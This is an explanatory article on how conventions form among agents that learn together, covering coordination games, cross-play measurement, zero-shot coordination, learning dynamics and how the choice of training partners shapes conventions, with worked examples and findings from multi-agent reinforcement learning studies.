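# How conventions form among agents that learn together, and how the training distribution shapes them

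## What a convention is and how incompatibility is measured

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners follow the same one. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Software agents that learn by practising together face similar choices, and they tend to settle on an answer that suits the partners they practised with. Agents from two separate training runs can therefore coordinate very well with partners from their own run but fail when paired with agents from the other.

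### Coordination games and Lewis's definition

Game theorists call the drivers' situation a coordination game because each player does better by choosing an action that fits the other's, and more than one pair of actions works. Suppose the two drivers share a score of 1 if they pass each other and 0 if they collide.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0 | 1 |

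A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both drivers keeping left is one equilibrium, and both keeping right is another, because a driver who switches sides alone loses the point. In a third, each driver tosses a fair coin to choose a side. Neither can gain by switching, because both sides are equally good against a coin toss, but the two collide half the time.

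The philosopher David Lewis built an account of convention on such games in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold and it is common knowledge that they do (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

1. All members of the population follow R.
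2. Each member expects the others to follow it too.
3. Their preferences about the possible combinations of actions are roughly alike.
4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that all conform to some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, provided that at least all but one did.

The fourth condition makes a convention stable without promises or enforcement. The fifth makes it arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also have worked. A convention can also have partners do different things. When a phone call drops, one person should call back and the other should wait, but either person can take either role.

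A trained neural network probably does not expect or prefer anything in Lewis's sense, and work on learning agents mostly keeps the behavioural core of his definition, which requires that the agents' behaviours fit together and that an alternative would have worked as well. Tyler Burge's criticism of Lewis makes this easier to accept. He pointed out that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention. On his view, a convention is arbitrary because of the situation and its history, and the participants need not be aware that it is.

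Drivers cannot choose a side of the road from the payoffs alone. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" leaves the payoff table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for keeping left is equally an argument for keeping right. People often solve this problem by using something outside the payoffs. Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York without communicating, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there has no higher payoff than meeting anywhere else, but it stands out, and game theorists call such an option a focal point. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, observe that focal points typically rely on labels that mean something to both parties because of a shared background. Two agents that know only the abstract game have no such background.

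### Policies, self-play and cross-play

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. In the cooperative tasks covered here, all agents receive the same reward.

Usually each agent observes only part of the situation, which leaves much more room for conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game and standard research test, players see their partner's cards but not their own and rely on a limited supply of hints about colour and number. A hint can then take on a meaning beyond its literal content. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard the first card", while a separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play the second card".

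Write J(x, y) for the expected total reward when policy x plays with policy y. Self-play is training or testing an agent with copies of itself, and the self-play score of x is J(x, x). Cross-play tests together agents that were trained separately, most often by running one program several times with different random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). For n agents, the scores of all pairings fill an n-by-n cross-play matrix. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard summary, in which the diagonal of the matrix supplies the self-play average and everything off the diagonal supplies the cross-play average:

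mean self-play = (1/n) × the sum of J(xᵢ, xᵢ) over all i

mean cross-play = 1/(n(n − 1)) × the sum of J(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i ≠ j

The cross-play gap is the difference between the self-play score and the cross-play score. If the two seats in a game differ, for instance because one player moves first, researchers score the pair in both seatings and average the results.

Take four separately trained drivers. L1 and L2 have learned to keep left, R1 and R2 to keep right.

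| | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **L2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **R1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **R2** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds four 1s, so mean self-play is 1. Of the twelve entries off the diagonal, four are 1 and eight are 0, so mean cross-play is 4/12, or 1/3. The gap of 2/3 reflects incompatibility that the self-play scores alone don't show.

Gaps can be larger in practice. Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with one leading self-play method, varying the seed and the network's structure. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another.

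An average can also hide the pattern inside the matrix. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, trained agents on a guessing game in which each player holds five face-up cards, each with a number and a letter. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card of its own as a hint. The pair scores 1 if the partner then picks the target. With one network design, separately trained agents averaged 0.76 in self-play but only 0.37 in cross-play, not far above the 0.28 that random play scores. But the matrix had two clear blocks, like the drivers' matrix above. Agents in one block hinted with the card most similar to the target and scored 0.77 with each other, while agents in the other hinted with the least similar card and scored 0.71. Pairs drawn from different blocks scored close to zero. Agents with a plain feedforward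 network averaged 0.27 in cross-play, and their matrix had no blocks because each run had developed its own private code.

### A formal definition

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), a paper about training agents to work with adaptable partners, formalizes the block pattern. Its April 2026 version defines a system of conventions as a collection of sets of policies with two margins, ε ≥ 0 and δ > ε.

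- For any two policies x and y in the same set, J(x, y) ≥ min(J(x, x), J(y, y)) − ε.
- For any two policies x and y in different sets, J(x, y) ≤ min(J(x, x), J(y, y)) − δ.

The benchmark is the lower of the two partners' self-play scores. Partners who share a convention score at most ε below it, and partners who don't share one score at least δ below it. Using the lower score prevents a difference in skill from being counted as a difference in convention. For example, a weak policy that scores 0.6 with itself and 0.6 with an expert still counts as compatible with the expert. The four drivers satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1, and they show that two conventions can have identical self-play scores and still be incompatible. In the card game, the averages give an ε of about 0.05 or less and a δ of about 0.7.

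The definition is too strict to classify every policy. For example, a fifth driver who watches the oncoming car and copies its side in time would pass everyone. This driver cannot belong to the left-keeping set, because it loses nothing with R1, and for similar reasons it cannot belong to the right-keeping set or form a set of its own. Likewise, if x works with y and y works with z, but x fails with z, no sorting into sets meets both conditions. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge that trained populations may contain such cases, and check for incompatibility empirically.

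### Finding conventions in the matrix

In the October 2026 version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues drop the two margins and allow conventions to overlap, since an adaptable policy can follow several. To find conventions in data, they compute the cross-play matrix X of a finite population of policies, then divide the population into groups in one of two ways.

The first is to cluster the rows. Row i lists how well policy i does with each member of the population, so policies with similar rows do well and badly with the same partners. Among the drivers, L1 and L2 have the row (1, 1, 0, 0), while R1 and R2 have (0, 0, 1, 1). Sriraman and colleagues measure the similarity of two rows as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. The similarity is 1 for two left-keepers and about 0.02 for a left-keeper and a right-keeper. Spectral clustering then splits the population where the similarities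 are weak.

The second way is to factorise the matrix as X ≈ ZWZᵀ. Z has a row for each policy and a column for each convention. Its entries range from 0 to 1 and measure how strongly each policy belongs to each convention. W is a diagonal matrix, and each diagonal entry is the score that partners get when both follow the corresponding convention. For the drivers, the rows of Z are (1, 0) for the left-keepers and (0, 1) for the right-keepers, both diagonal entries of W are 1, and ZWZᵀ equals X exactly. With real data, a numerical search finds the Z and W that bring ZWZᵀ closest to X, and each policy is assigned to the convention with the largest entry in its row of Z.

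For both methods, the researcher must choose the number of conventions in advance. Sriraman and colleagues set it from their knowledge of each task, for example six where agents must meet at one of six landmarks. Both methods also have difficulty with conventions that assign different roles. Suppose two agents always ring back after a dropped call and two always wait. The two callers have identical rows, so clustering puts them together, although they never get through to each other. Factorisation with a diagonal W assumes that agents who follow the same convention are compatible. Sriraman and colleagues state this assumption, and their tasks roughly satisfy it. They name the reliance on scores as a main limitation, since agents' actions could show differences that scores miss. Methods of this kind can find only conventions that at least one agent in the population follows.

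### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Researchers study two versions of the problem of unfamiliar partners. The broader and older one is ad hoc teamwork, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. The teammates may be of any kind, good or bad, and the agent typically has to learn about them while working with them.

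Hu and colleagues introduced the narrower problem of zero-shot coordination in 2020. An agent must coordinate with an independently developed partner at their first meeting, without joint training or prior communication, and the partner has also been built for such meetings. In the set-up described in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the parties agree on a learning rule, implement it independently without agreeing on seeds, and then pair their agents in cross-play. Each agent's policy is fixed by then, though it may still respond to what the partner does during the game. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023) treats zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which the agent has a single teammate and knows that this teammate has computed an optimal solution.

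Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination can call for opposite behaviour. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play each settle on one of the nine. An ad hoc agent paired with one of them can do no better than pick among the nine, and it matches its partner about one time in nine. Two agents designed for zero-shot coordination both pull the tenth lever, the only one with a unique value, and score 0.9 every time. An agent that pulled the tenth lever with a self-play partner would score nothing.

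### When high cross-play misleads

Low cross-play between seeds is good evidence of incompatible conventions, provided the agents are competent in self-play. High cross-play is harder to interpret, because all the runs may have reached the same convention by chance. If each training run is equally likely to produce agents that drive on the left or the right, four runs all agree one time in eight, and mean cross-play is then a perfect 1. More runs make this coincidence less likely, but they help much less when the learning process is biased toward one convention. If nine in ten runs produce agents that drive on the left, four runs all agree about two times in three, and expected cross-play is 0.82 however many runs there are. Despite this high score, a driver who keeps right will collide with nine in ten of these agents.

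In the card game of Ma and colleagues, the agents that hinted by similarity also understood people. Given hints from ten university students, they guessed right 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the students among themselves. In simple test cases with an obvious human choice, the agents in the other block almost always chose the opposite. If every seed had ended up in that second block, cross-play would have been fairly high, at 0.71, but the agents would very probably have failed with people. Ma and colleagues therefore call good cross-play between seeds necessary but not sufficient for working with humans.

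Hu and colleagues saw something similar in Hanabi, where a self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds but only 9.15 with twenty people from a board game club. The players' skill may explain some of the drop, since none was an expert, but not all of it, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions.

Agents can also agree because their developers share code. Treutlein and colleagues proved that, in one formal version of zero-shot coordination, the optimal method breaks ties between equally good policies by an arbitrary rule that all parties share. In their experiments, the rule was a randomly initialised neural network that ranked the candidates. Cross-play scores rose nearly to the maximum, but only because the parties had in effect agreed on a convention beforehand. They concluded that the formal problem did not capture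 the purpose of zero-shot coordination, and proposed letting developers share high-level ideas but not seeds, parameters or code.

Few studies come close to testing that standard, because having several teams build the same method independently is expensive. Wolski and colleagues approximated it by varying the details of one program, such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule. They kept the eleven variants that played competently and trained eight seeds of each. The mean cross-play score was 4.89 within a variant and 4.85 between variants, which is not a meaningful difference. This suggests that coding details have little effect on compatibility, but the test covers only one game and one method. That method was designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, so plain self-play might do worse.

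Another check is to pair agents with partners that other algorithms produced. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) reports cross-play both within and between algorithms. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that agents with the same architecture may carry implicit knowledge of one another, and pairs each tested agent with 40 partners from four ordinary self-play methods. Such a test is more likely to reveal a convention peculiar to one algorithm. However, the score depends on which partners are in the pool, and an agent that pulled the 0.9 lever would do badly with these 40 even though nothing is wrong with its policy.

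## How agents that learn together settle on one convention

Two learning agents that repeatedly play the drivers' game nearly always end up keeping to the same side, even though the payoffs favour neither side. Each agent adjusts to what the other does, so a small early lean toward one side grows until both follow it. Which side they settle on depends on the payoffs, where the agents start and how they learn.

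### The threshold between two conventions

Consider a game with two actions, A and B. Both players receive a if they match on A, b if they match on B, and 0 if they mismatch. Let p be the probability that the partner plays A. On average,

playing A pays a × p

playing B pays b × (1 − p)

so A pays more when

p > b/(a + b)

A learner whose partner is above this threshold will play A more often. The partner faces the same calculation, so it then has more reason to play A too. Below the threshold, the same feedback leads both learners to play B.

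Many learning methods make small changes that raise the expected payoff. If an agent plays A with probability x and the other agent plays A with probability p, the first agent's expected payoff changes with x at a rate of (a + b)p − b. This rate is zero when p is at the threshold, positive above it and negative below it, and its size grows with the distance from the threshold. If a = 2 and b = 1, the threshold is 1/3. Suppose both agents start with the same probability of playing A and change it by 0.1 times the rate at each step. From a start of 0.4, the probability rises to 0.42, then 0.446, and reaches 1 on the ninth step. From a start of 0.3, it falls to 0.29, then 0.277, and reaches 0 on the ninth step.

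When a = b, the threshold is 1/2 and the convention depends only on where the agents start. In a neural network, the starting point comes from random initial weights and random early moves, so the random seed in effect determines the convention. With a = 2 and b = 1, if the agents' shared starting probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, two thirds of starts end at A and one third end at B, where both agents receive half the reward. If the agents start on opposite sides of the threshold, each moves toward the action the other is moving away from, and the result depends on their distances from the threshold and their learning speeds.

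The threshold is also an equilibrium, which in the drivers' game means that both drivers toss a coin. Learners rarely stay there because any small departure from it grows.

### Settling on the worse outcome

Two learners can also fail to reach the better convention from most starting points. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

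| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag earns 4p points on average, where p is now the chance that the partner hunts stag. Hunting hare earns 3 points whatever the partner does, so stag is better only when p exceeds 3/4. Two learners that both start at 0.7 will settle on hare, although each began by hunting stag most of the time. If both learners in a pair start at the same probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, three quarters of pairs end up with 3 points each when they could have had 4.

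Game theorists call hare the risk-dominant choice, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more on average against a partner equally likely to play either. Against such a partner, hare earns 3 points and stag earns 2. We can also identify the risk-dominant action by comparing how much a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A player loses 1 point by leaving joint stag and 3 by leaving joint hare, so the threshold for stag is 3/(1 + 3). In the earlier game with a = 2 and b = 1, action A is risk-dominant and also has the higher equilibrium payoff.

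Once both players hunt hare, neither gains by switching to stag alone, since a lone stag hunter earns 0 points instead of 3. Random exploration does little to change this. If each agent tries stag 5% of the time, an agent that tries it finds its partner doing the same one time in twenty and earns 0.2 points on average. It therefore learns to avoid stag, even though hunting stag together is the best outcome. When several conventions are equally good, the established one persists for the same reason.

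### Learning from accumulated rewards

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked whether a population could reach a convention if each agent knew only its own history. In their model, two randomly chosen agents meet in each round and play a coordination game that scores 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The agents cannot use the names of the actions or the identities of their partners. Shoham and Tennenholtz justify this restriction with the example of factory robots that must all adopt the same one of two attachment parts, neither of which existed when the robots were built. A designer could not have told the robots which part to use, but could have given them a general rule for learning from experience.

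Under Shoham and Tennenholtz's highest-cumulative-reward rule, an agent switches actions if the other action has earned a larger total over the last m rounds than its current one. For example, an agent that has played A five times, with two matches and three mismatches, has a total of −1 for A. If it has never tried B, its total for B is 0, so it switches. If a mismatch earned 0 instead of a negative reward, the total for A could never fall below 0, and an agent that had never tried B would never do so. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their results rely on this distinction between positive and negative rewards.

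In this game, the rule amounts to following the majority. An agent that plays A and gets −1 can infer that its partner played B, and Shoham and Tennenholtz show that the rule always selects the action the agent's partners have played more often. In effect, the agent estimates p from memory and compares it with 1/2.

They proved that, whatever actions the agents start with, the population reaches a convention with a probability as close to 1 as desired, given enough rounds, and then never leaves it. The proof assumes that the memory m is larger than the number of agents and much larger than the payoffs. It also covers a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the rule leads everyone to cooperate although each agent would gain by defecting. In simulations of that game, cooperation emerged too slowly for the rule to be practical, but the result means that the learning rule can matter as much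 as the game's equilibria.

If each of n agents relies only on its own history, no rule can guarantee a convention in fewer than roughly n log n rounds. An agent that starts with a different action from the eventual convention cannot switch until it is randomly picked to play, and it takes about n log n rounds to pick every agent at least once.

Shoham and Tennenholtz then varied how much the agents remembered and how often they reconsidered their choice. They ran 4,000 trials per setting, usually with 100 agents. Longer delays between updates led to fewer successful trials, even though agents could gather more evidence before each decision. Agents reached agreement more often when they cleared their memory each time they switched actions. More than 85% of them agreed within 800 rounds in 3,298 trials, compared with 3,010 when they remembered everything.

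The best fixed memory covered the last 2n to 3n rounds. Only two of the n agents play in each round, so a memory of that length holds about four to six of an agent's own meetings. With a memory of 3n rounds, all agents agreed in fewer than 3n log n rounds, close to the theoretical limit. Forgetting helps because old records describe partners that have since changed their behaviour. For the same reason, agents that updated only once every 100 rounds or more did better if they also cleared their memory at each update.

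Adding possible conventions slowed agreement only mildly. Their number had to more than quadruple before the number of successful trials halved.

### Habit-like conventions among agents with different tastes

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied agents that preferred different outcomes and first had to discover what they could coordinate on. In a two-action game, by contrast, an agent can try every option in two moves. Their agents used model-free reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts estimates of how much reward actions bring but does not plan ahead with a model of the world. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience.

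In the game Allelopathic Harvest, 24 agents share a field of 685 berry plants, usually in five colours. An agent earns 2 points for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. It can also replant an unripe berry in a different colour, but this takes time it could have spent eating. Agents can also zap each other out of the game for 200 steps. Berries ripen much faster when many plants share their colour, so the group eats most when the entire field is one colour. Each single-colour field is a possible convention, and agents with different tastes prefer different ones. Köster and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about tastes and growth, no agent gains by acting alone to break up such a field.

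They first compared four combinations of starting field and tastes.

| Field at the start | Agents' tastes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | Highest rewards |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Agents learned to leave the field yellow and ate just as many berries |
| Five colours | All prefer one colour | One colour spread to about 58% of the field |
| Five colours | Four equal groups | Groups competed to replant the field, and rewards were lowest |

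In the third case, all the agents wanted the same colour, but once that colour passed 58%, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others. In another test, all 24 agents preferred red but started each episode in a yellow field. They did not convert it to red, although doing so would have doubled the value of every berry. As in the stag hunt, the better outcome required many agents to act together, and the first to act would have lost the most.

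When Köster and colleagues gave agents different favourite colours, enlarging the group that preferred yellow led some runs to produce large yellow fields and high rewards, but a large group did not guarantee this. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group at first planted its own favourite colour. The blue group and later the yellow group then switched to planting red, the favourite of the largest group, giving up their preferred outcome to get the benefits of coordination. Other seeds gave similar results.

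Strength of preference and brightness also influenced which colour spread. When 16 agents mildly preferred one colour and 8 preferred another very strongly, the smaller group could shift the population towards its colour. With four groups of six, making one colour brighter on the screen was enough to make it spread furthest. The added brightness did not change the rewards, but the brighter colour had a larger effect on the networks' visual processing. It acted as a focal point does for people, but the agents did not need to reason about what others would notice.

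In a final test, Köster and colleagues examined whether agents could change conventions quickly. They trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. They filled the 24 places in each episode by drawing from these networks at random, with repeats allowed. The most commonly preferred colour could therefore change from one episode to the next, and agents that noticed could have coordinated on a different colour each time, but the agents did not learn to do this. Köster and colleagues compare the result to habit, which changes through repeated experience and responds slowly when circumstances change.

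The agents did have some of what they needed to adapt. Their networks had a short-term memory, and each agent took on the colour it had last planted, so others could see what it was doing. But this was one training set-up, and other model-free agents might learn to switch. The stronger finding is that agents can form a convention, even against some of their own preferences, without planning and without the common knowledge that Lewis's definition requires.

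### Local agreement in networks

In the models above, any agent could meet any other. If agents meet only their neighbours, different parts of a population can settle on different conventions and then stop changing. Lipowska and Lipowski (2018), in *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, demonstrated this with agents choosing a word for an object. Each agent keeps a weight for every word, and all weights start at 1. A speaker chooses word i with probability

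wᵢ^α / (the sum of wₖ^α over all words k)

and then both speaker and hearer add 1 to the weight of that word. In most of the simulations α was 2, so a word with twice the weight of another was four times as likely to be chosen. This makes early leads grow. With α = 1, no word came to dominate, even among neighbours.

In a population of 100,000 agents that could all meet one another, nearly everyone came to use the same word. The same happened on random networks where agents had an average of ten neighbours, but not on those with an average of two or three. On a square grid of 10,000 agents, patches formed in which neighbours used the same word. These patches hardly changed between times 1,000 and 10,000, where one unit of time gives each agent an average of one turn as speaker. An agent that has used a word thousands of times gives it so much weight that a few neighbours using another word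 have little effect.

Occasionally replacing agents solved the problem. Lipowska and Lipowski gave each chosen speaker a 1 in 10,000 chance of being replaced by a newcomer with fresh weights, and the patches on the grid then kept growing. As in Shoham and Tennenholtz's simulations, losing old information helped the population agree.

This simple version has no failures, because the hearer strengthens whatever word it hears. Lipowska and Lipowski also tested a harder game with ten objects, in which the hearer had to guess which object the speaker meant and the agents learned only from correct guesses. When all 10,000 agents could meet and had 50 words available, they settled on almost exactly one word per object. With 30 words, some words kept several meanings and communication was less reliable. Replacing agents at the same low rate again produced a clear vocabulary.

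*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) tested how network shape and memory together affect consensus in populations of language model agents. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not learn during the experiment, so each agent adapted only through a record of its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions in its prompt. In each round of a naming game, two neighbours each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Without any history, the model chose the letters about equally often.

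Every population had 16 agents with three neighbours each. Four of the eight networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering, and the other four were centralised, with longer paths and tighter local clusters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each combination of network and memory 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 rounds each. The settling time below is the number of rounds before the count of letters in use stayed close to its final level.

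| Network | Interactions remembered | Final share of matches | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks but greatly sped it up in centralised ones. However, clusters in the centralised networks settled on their own letters, and these networks ended with more competing conventions than decentralised ones at every memory length. Longer memory also left more letters in use in both types of network. Agents that linked different clusters had the lowest success because their neighbours gave them conflicting evidence, and longer memory lowered their success further. Agents can therefore match in a high share of meetings while several incompatible conventions remain, as long as most meetings take place within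 a cluster.

The agents' choices fit the threshold account fairly well. Fictitious play, a rule that estimates how often partners choose each letter and picks the best response, predicted the choices better than a rule based on the agent's own average payoffs. Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, matched Gemini's choice in about 95% and 94% of 240 sampled decisions. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not rerun the full simulations with these models, so small differences in behaviour could still add up over many rounds. The agents answered without reasoning first, and newer models that reason about their neighbours might behave differently.

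### Alternating between speaking and listening

Even agents that communicate well may not share a convention. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of agents on a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same images. The speaker sends one of 100 symbols to identify a target image, which the listener tries to pick out. Agents in the main design alternated between the two roles. In a comparison design, half always spoke and half always listened.

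The researchers measured conventionality as the probability that two agents use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. They trained populations of ten agents on sets of ten celebrity faces until 95% of exchanges succeeded. Conventionality was 74% when agents alternated roles but only 16% when roles were fixed. The fixed-role agents also needed about 20 million interactions to reach 95% success, compared with 500,000 for agents that alternated.

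When each agent only speaks or only listens, speakers can keep using different symbols for the same thing, because a listener can learn several. If one speaker uses symbol 12 for a smiling face and another uses symbol 40, a listener that has learned both will understand each of them. The speakers therefore have little reason to agree, and meeting many partners does not by itself give them one. These listeners are like the driver in the previous section who copies the oncoming car's side, since both adapt to their partners and so allow incompatible habits to persist. An agent that both speaks and listens can reuse the symbols it has understood as a listener, so successful symbols spread.

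Part of the effect came from a training objective that rewarded listeners for imitating the speaker's choice of symbol. After two million interactions on the face task, alternating agents reached 83% conventionality with this objective and 68% without it. Adding the objective to the fixed-role design raised conventionality only from 14% to 19%, so most of the increase came from alternating roles.

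The result held in much larger populations. On a simpler task with two objects per scene, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all reached 91% to 92% conventionality after an average of 100,000 interactions per agent. Success fell slightly with population size, from 99.0% to 95.9%.

Toquebiau and colleagues also found that shared conventions made a language easier to learn. They varied the strength of the imitation objective in populations of 100 agents on a colour task, then added a newcomer that only listened. Newcomers needed about 10,000 interactions to understand 95% of messages in populations trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with the strongest imitation, which were the most conventional. Frequent updates also helped, much as they did for Shoham and Tennenholtz. Agents that completed 10 to 500 interactions with one partner before each update were less successful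 and less conventional than agents that updated after every interaction.

### Different seeds, different conventions

If a run's starting point determines which convention its agents settle on, separate runs of the same algorithm should sometimes produce different conventions. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, tested this in a chase game and in battles from the video game StarCraft II. They trained teams with five standard algorithms, using five seeds for each, then formed mixed teams by combining agents from two runs of the same algorithm. Overall, teams that had trained together scored higher than mixed teams.

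Wang and colleagues wanted varied teammates for a later experiment, so they chose tasks in which the effect was significant and excluded several others, including battles between equal teams of three or eight marines. Their results therefore show that different seeds can lead to incompatible conventions, but not that they usually do. In some tasks, the runs may all find the same solution, or the agents may not need to coordinate closely.

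Mixing teams trained with different algorithms lowered scores by a similar range of amounts. In a battle of five marines against six, teams trained with the algorithm MAPPO scored 18.8 out of 20 by themselves, but 8.8 when mixed with teams trained with another algorithm, VDN. In a battle of ten against eleven, the scores were 19.9 and 16.5. Algorithms differ in more than the conventions they reach, so these gaps are less direct evidence about conventions than the comparison between seeds.

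A low cross-play score does not show what the teams do differently. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, tried to find these differences in the agents' networks. The networks used attention, which gives each teammate a weight according to how much its information contributes to a decision. Each StarCraft team had a Strike unit for ranged damage, a Vanguard for the front line and a Support unit. Every agent received labels for its own role and its teammates' roles. Hong averaged the weights over five seeds to see which roles attended to which.

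Hong measured how concentrated the attention pattern was by the standard deviation of the attention weights, which was 0.246. A similar measure for a plain network without attention gave 0.055. This comparison overstates the difference. The published weights give 0.246 when the calculation includes three zeros, one for each role's attention to itself, which the design fixes in advance. With those zeros included, the result would be 0.236 even if every agent split its attention evenly between its two teammates.

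The number of seeds also affected the findings. With three seeds, Strike appeared to attend mainly to Vanguard, contrary to Hong's prediction that it would favour Support. With five seeds, it favoured Support in four runs, and Hong attributed the earlier result to the small sample. The average weights were still close, at 0.527 for Support and 0.473 for Vanguard. Removing one layer from the network reversed the preference, with an average weight of 0.751 on Vanguard.

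Hong cautions that attention weights do not establish what causes an agent's behaviour. Averages over seeds can also mislead if the runs have learned different conventions. Vanguard gave Strike an average weight of 0.565, but the standard deviation between seeds was 0.203, so individual runs may have had quite different patterns. Similarly, averaging drivers who keep left with drivers who keep right would hide the preference each driver has.

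## How the choice of training partners shapes conventions

Two learners that practise only with each other settle on whichever convention their early moves favour. Adding other training partners can change which convention they reach. It can also teach an agent to follow several conventions and choose between them depending on its partner.

### How fixed partners move the threshold

Take the two-action game again, where matching on A pays a and matching on B pays b. Suppose a fraction e of an agent's training partners always play B, and the rest are learners that play A with probability p. The agent then meets A with probability (1 − e)p, so A pays more when

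p > b/((a + b)(1 − e))

With a = 2 and b = 1, fixing half the partners on B raises the threshold from 1/3 to 2/3. Two learners that start at 0.4, which reached A on the ninth step in the previous section, now reach B on the seventh. If learners start at a random shared probability, the proportion that end at A falls from two thirds to one third. Once e exceeds 2/3, the threshold is above 1 and A is never the better choice, even though matching on A gives twice the payoff of matching on B.

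Fixed partners can also help learners reach the better convention, A. If a fraction e of partners always play A and the rest play it with probability p, the agent meets A with probability e + (1 − e)p. With the same payoffs, learners converge on A from every starting point once e exceeds 1/3.

### Recognising a partner

These calculations assume that the agent treats all partners alike. If a pair plays several rounds, an agent with a memory can do better. Suppose the same game lasts 20 rounds, half the partners always play A and half always play B. An agent that always plays A earns 40 points with the first group and none with the second, an average of 20. An agent that opens with A and then copies its partner's last move also earns 40 with the first group. With the second it earns 19, one point less than if it had known to play B from the start, so its average is 29.5.

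Researchers usually train such agents in two stages. They build a population of m partners and freeze their policies, then train a new agent to be the best response to the whole population. This is the policy π that maximises

(1/m) × the sum of J(π, πⱼ) over all partners πⱼ

Frozen partners do not learn, so the new agent must adapt to them. It typically has a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. This lets the agent change its behaviour in response to what the partner has done, even though the network's weights stay fixed during an episode. Sriraman and colleagues describe the partner's identity as a hidden variable that the agent infers from the interaction. In their 20-round matching game, most agents trained by existing methods matched a fixed partner within one to three rounds.

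A recurrent policy may also learn about a partner's ability. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tests this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. It trains a simple classifier to predict a partner's speed or competence from the network's memory. The comparisons include an agent that cannot influence its partners, and the paper concludes that recurrent agents model their partners only when doing so matters. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent both to play the game and to predict its next state. The agent's memory came to reflect its partner's skill, and the agent predicted the movements of artificial partners well above chance.

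Training with varied partners does not guarantee this kind of adaptation. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may instead learn one routine that works tolerably with everyone, or ignore its partner. The agent has a reason to tell partners apart only if doing so raises its score.

### Building a varied population

The simplest way to get different partners is to train several self-play agents from different seeds. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, also used earlier versions of the same agents as partners, in a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents and saved three checkpoints of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward and fully trained. They intended the seeds to provide different conventions and the checkpoints to provide different levels of skill.

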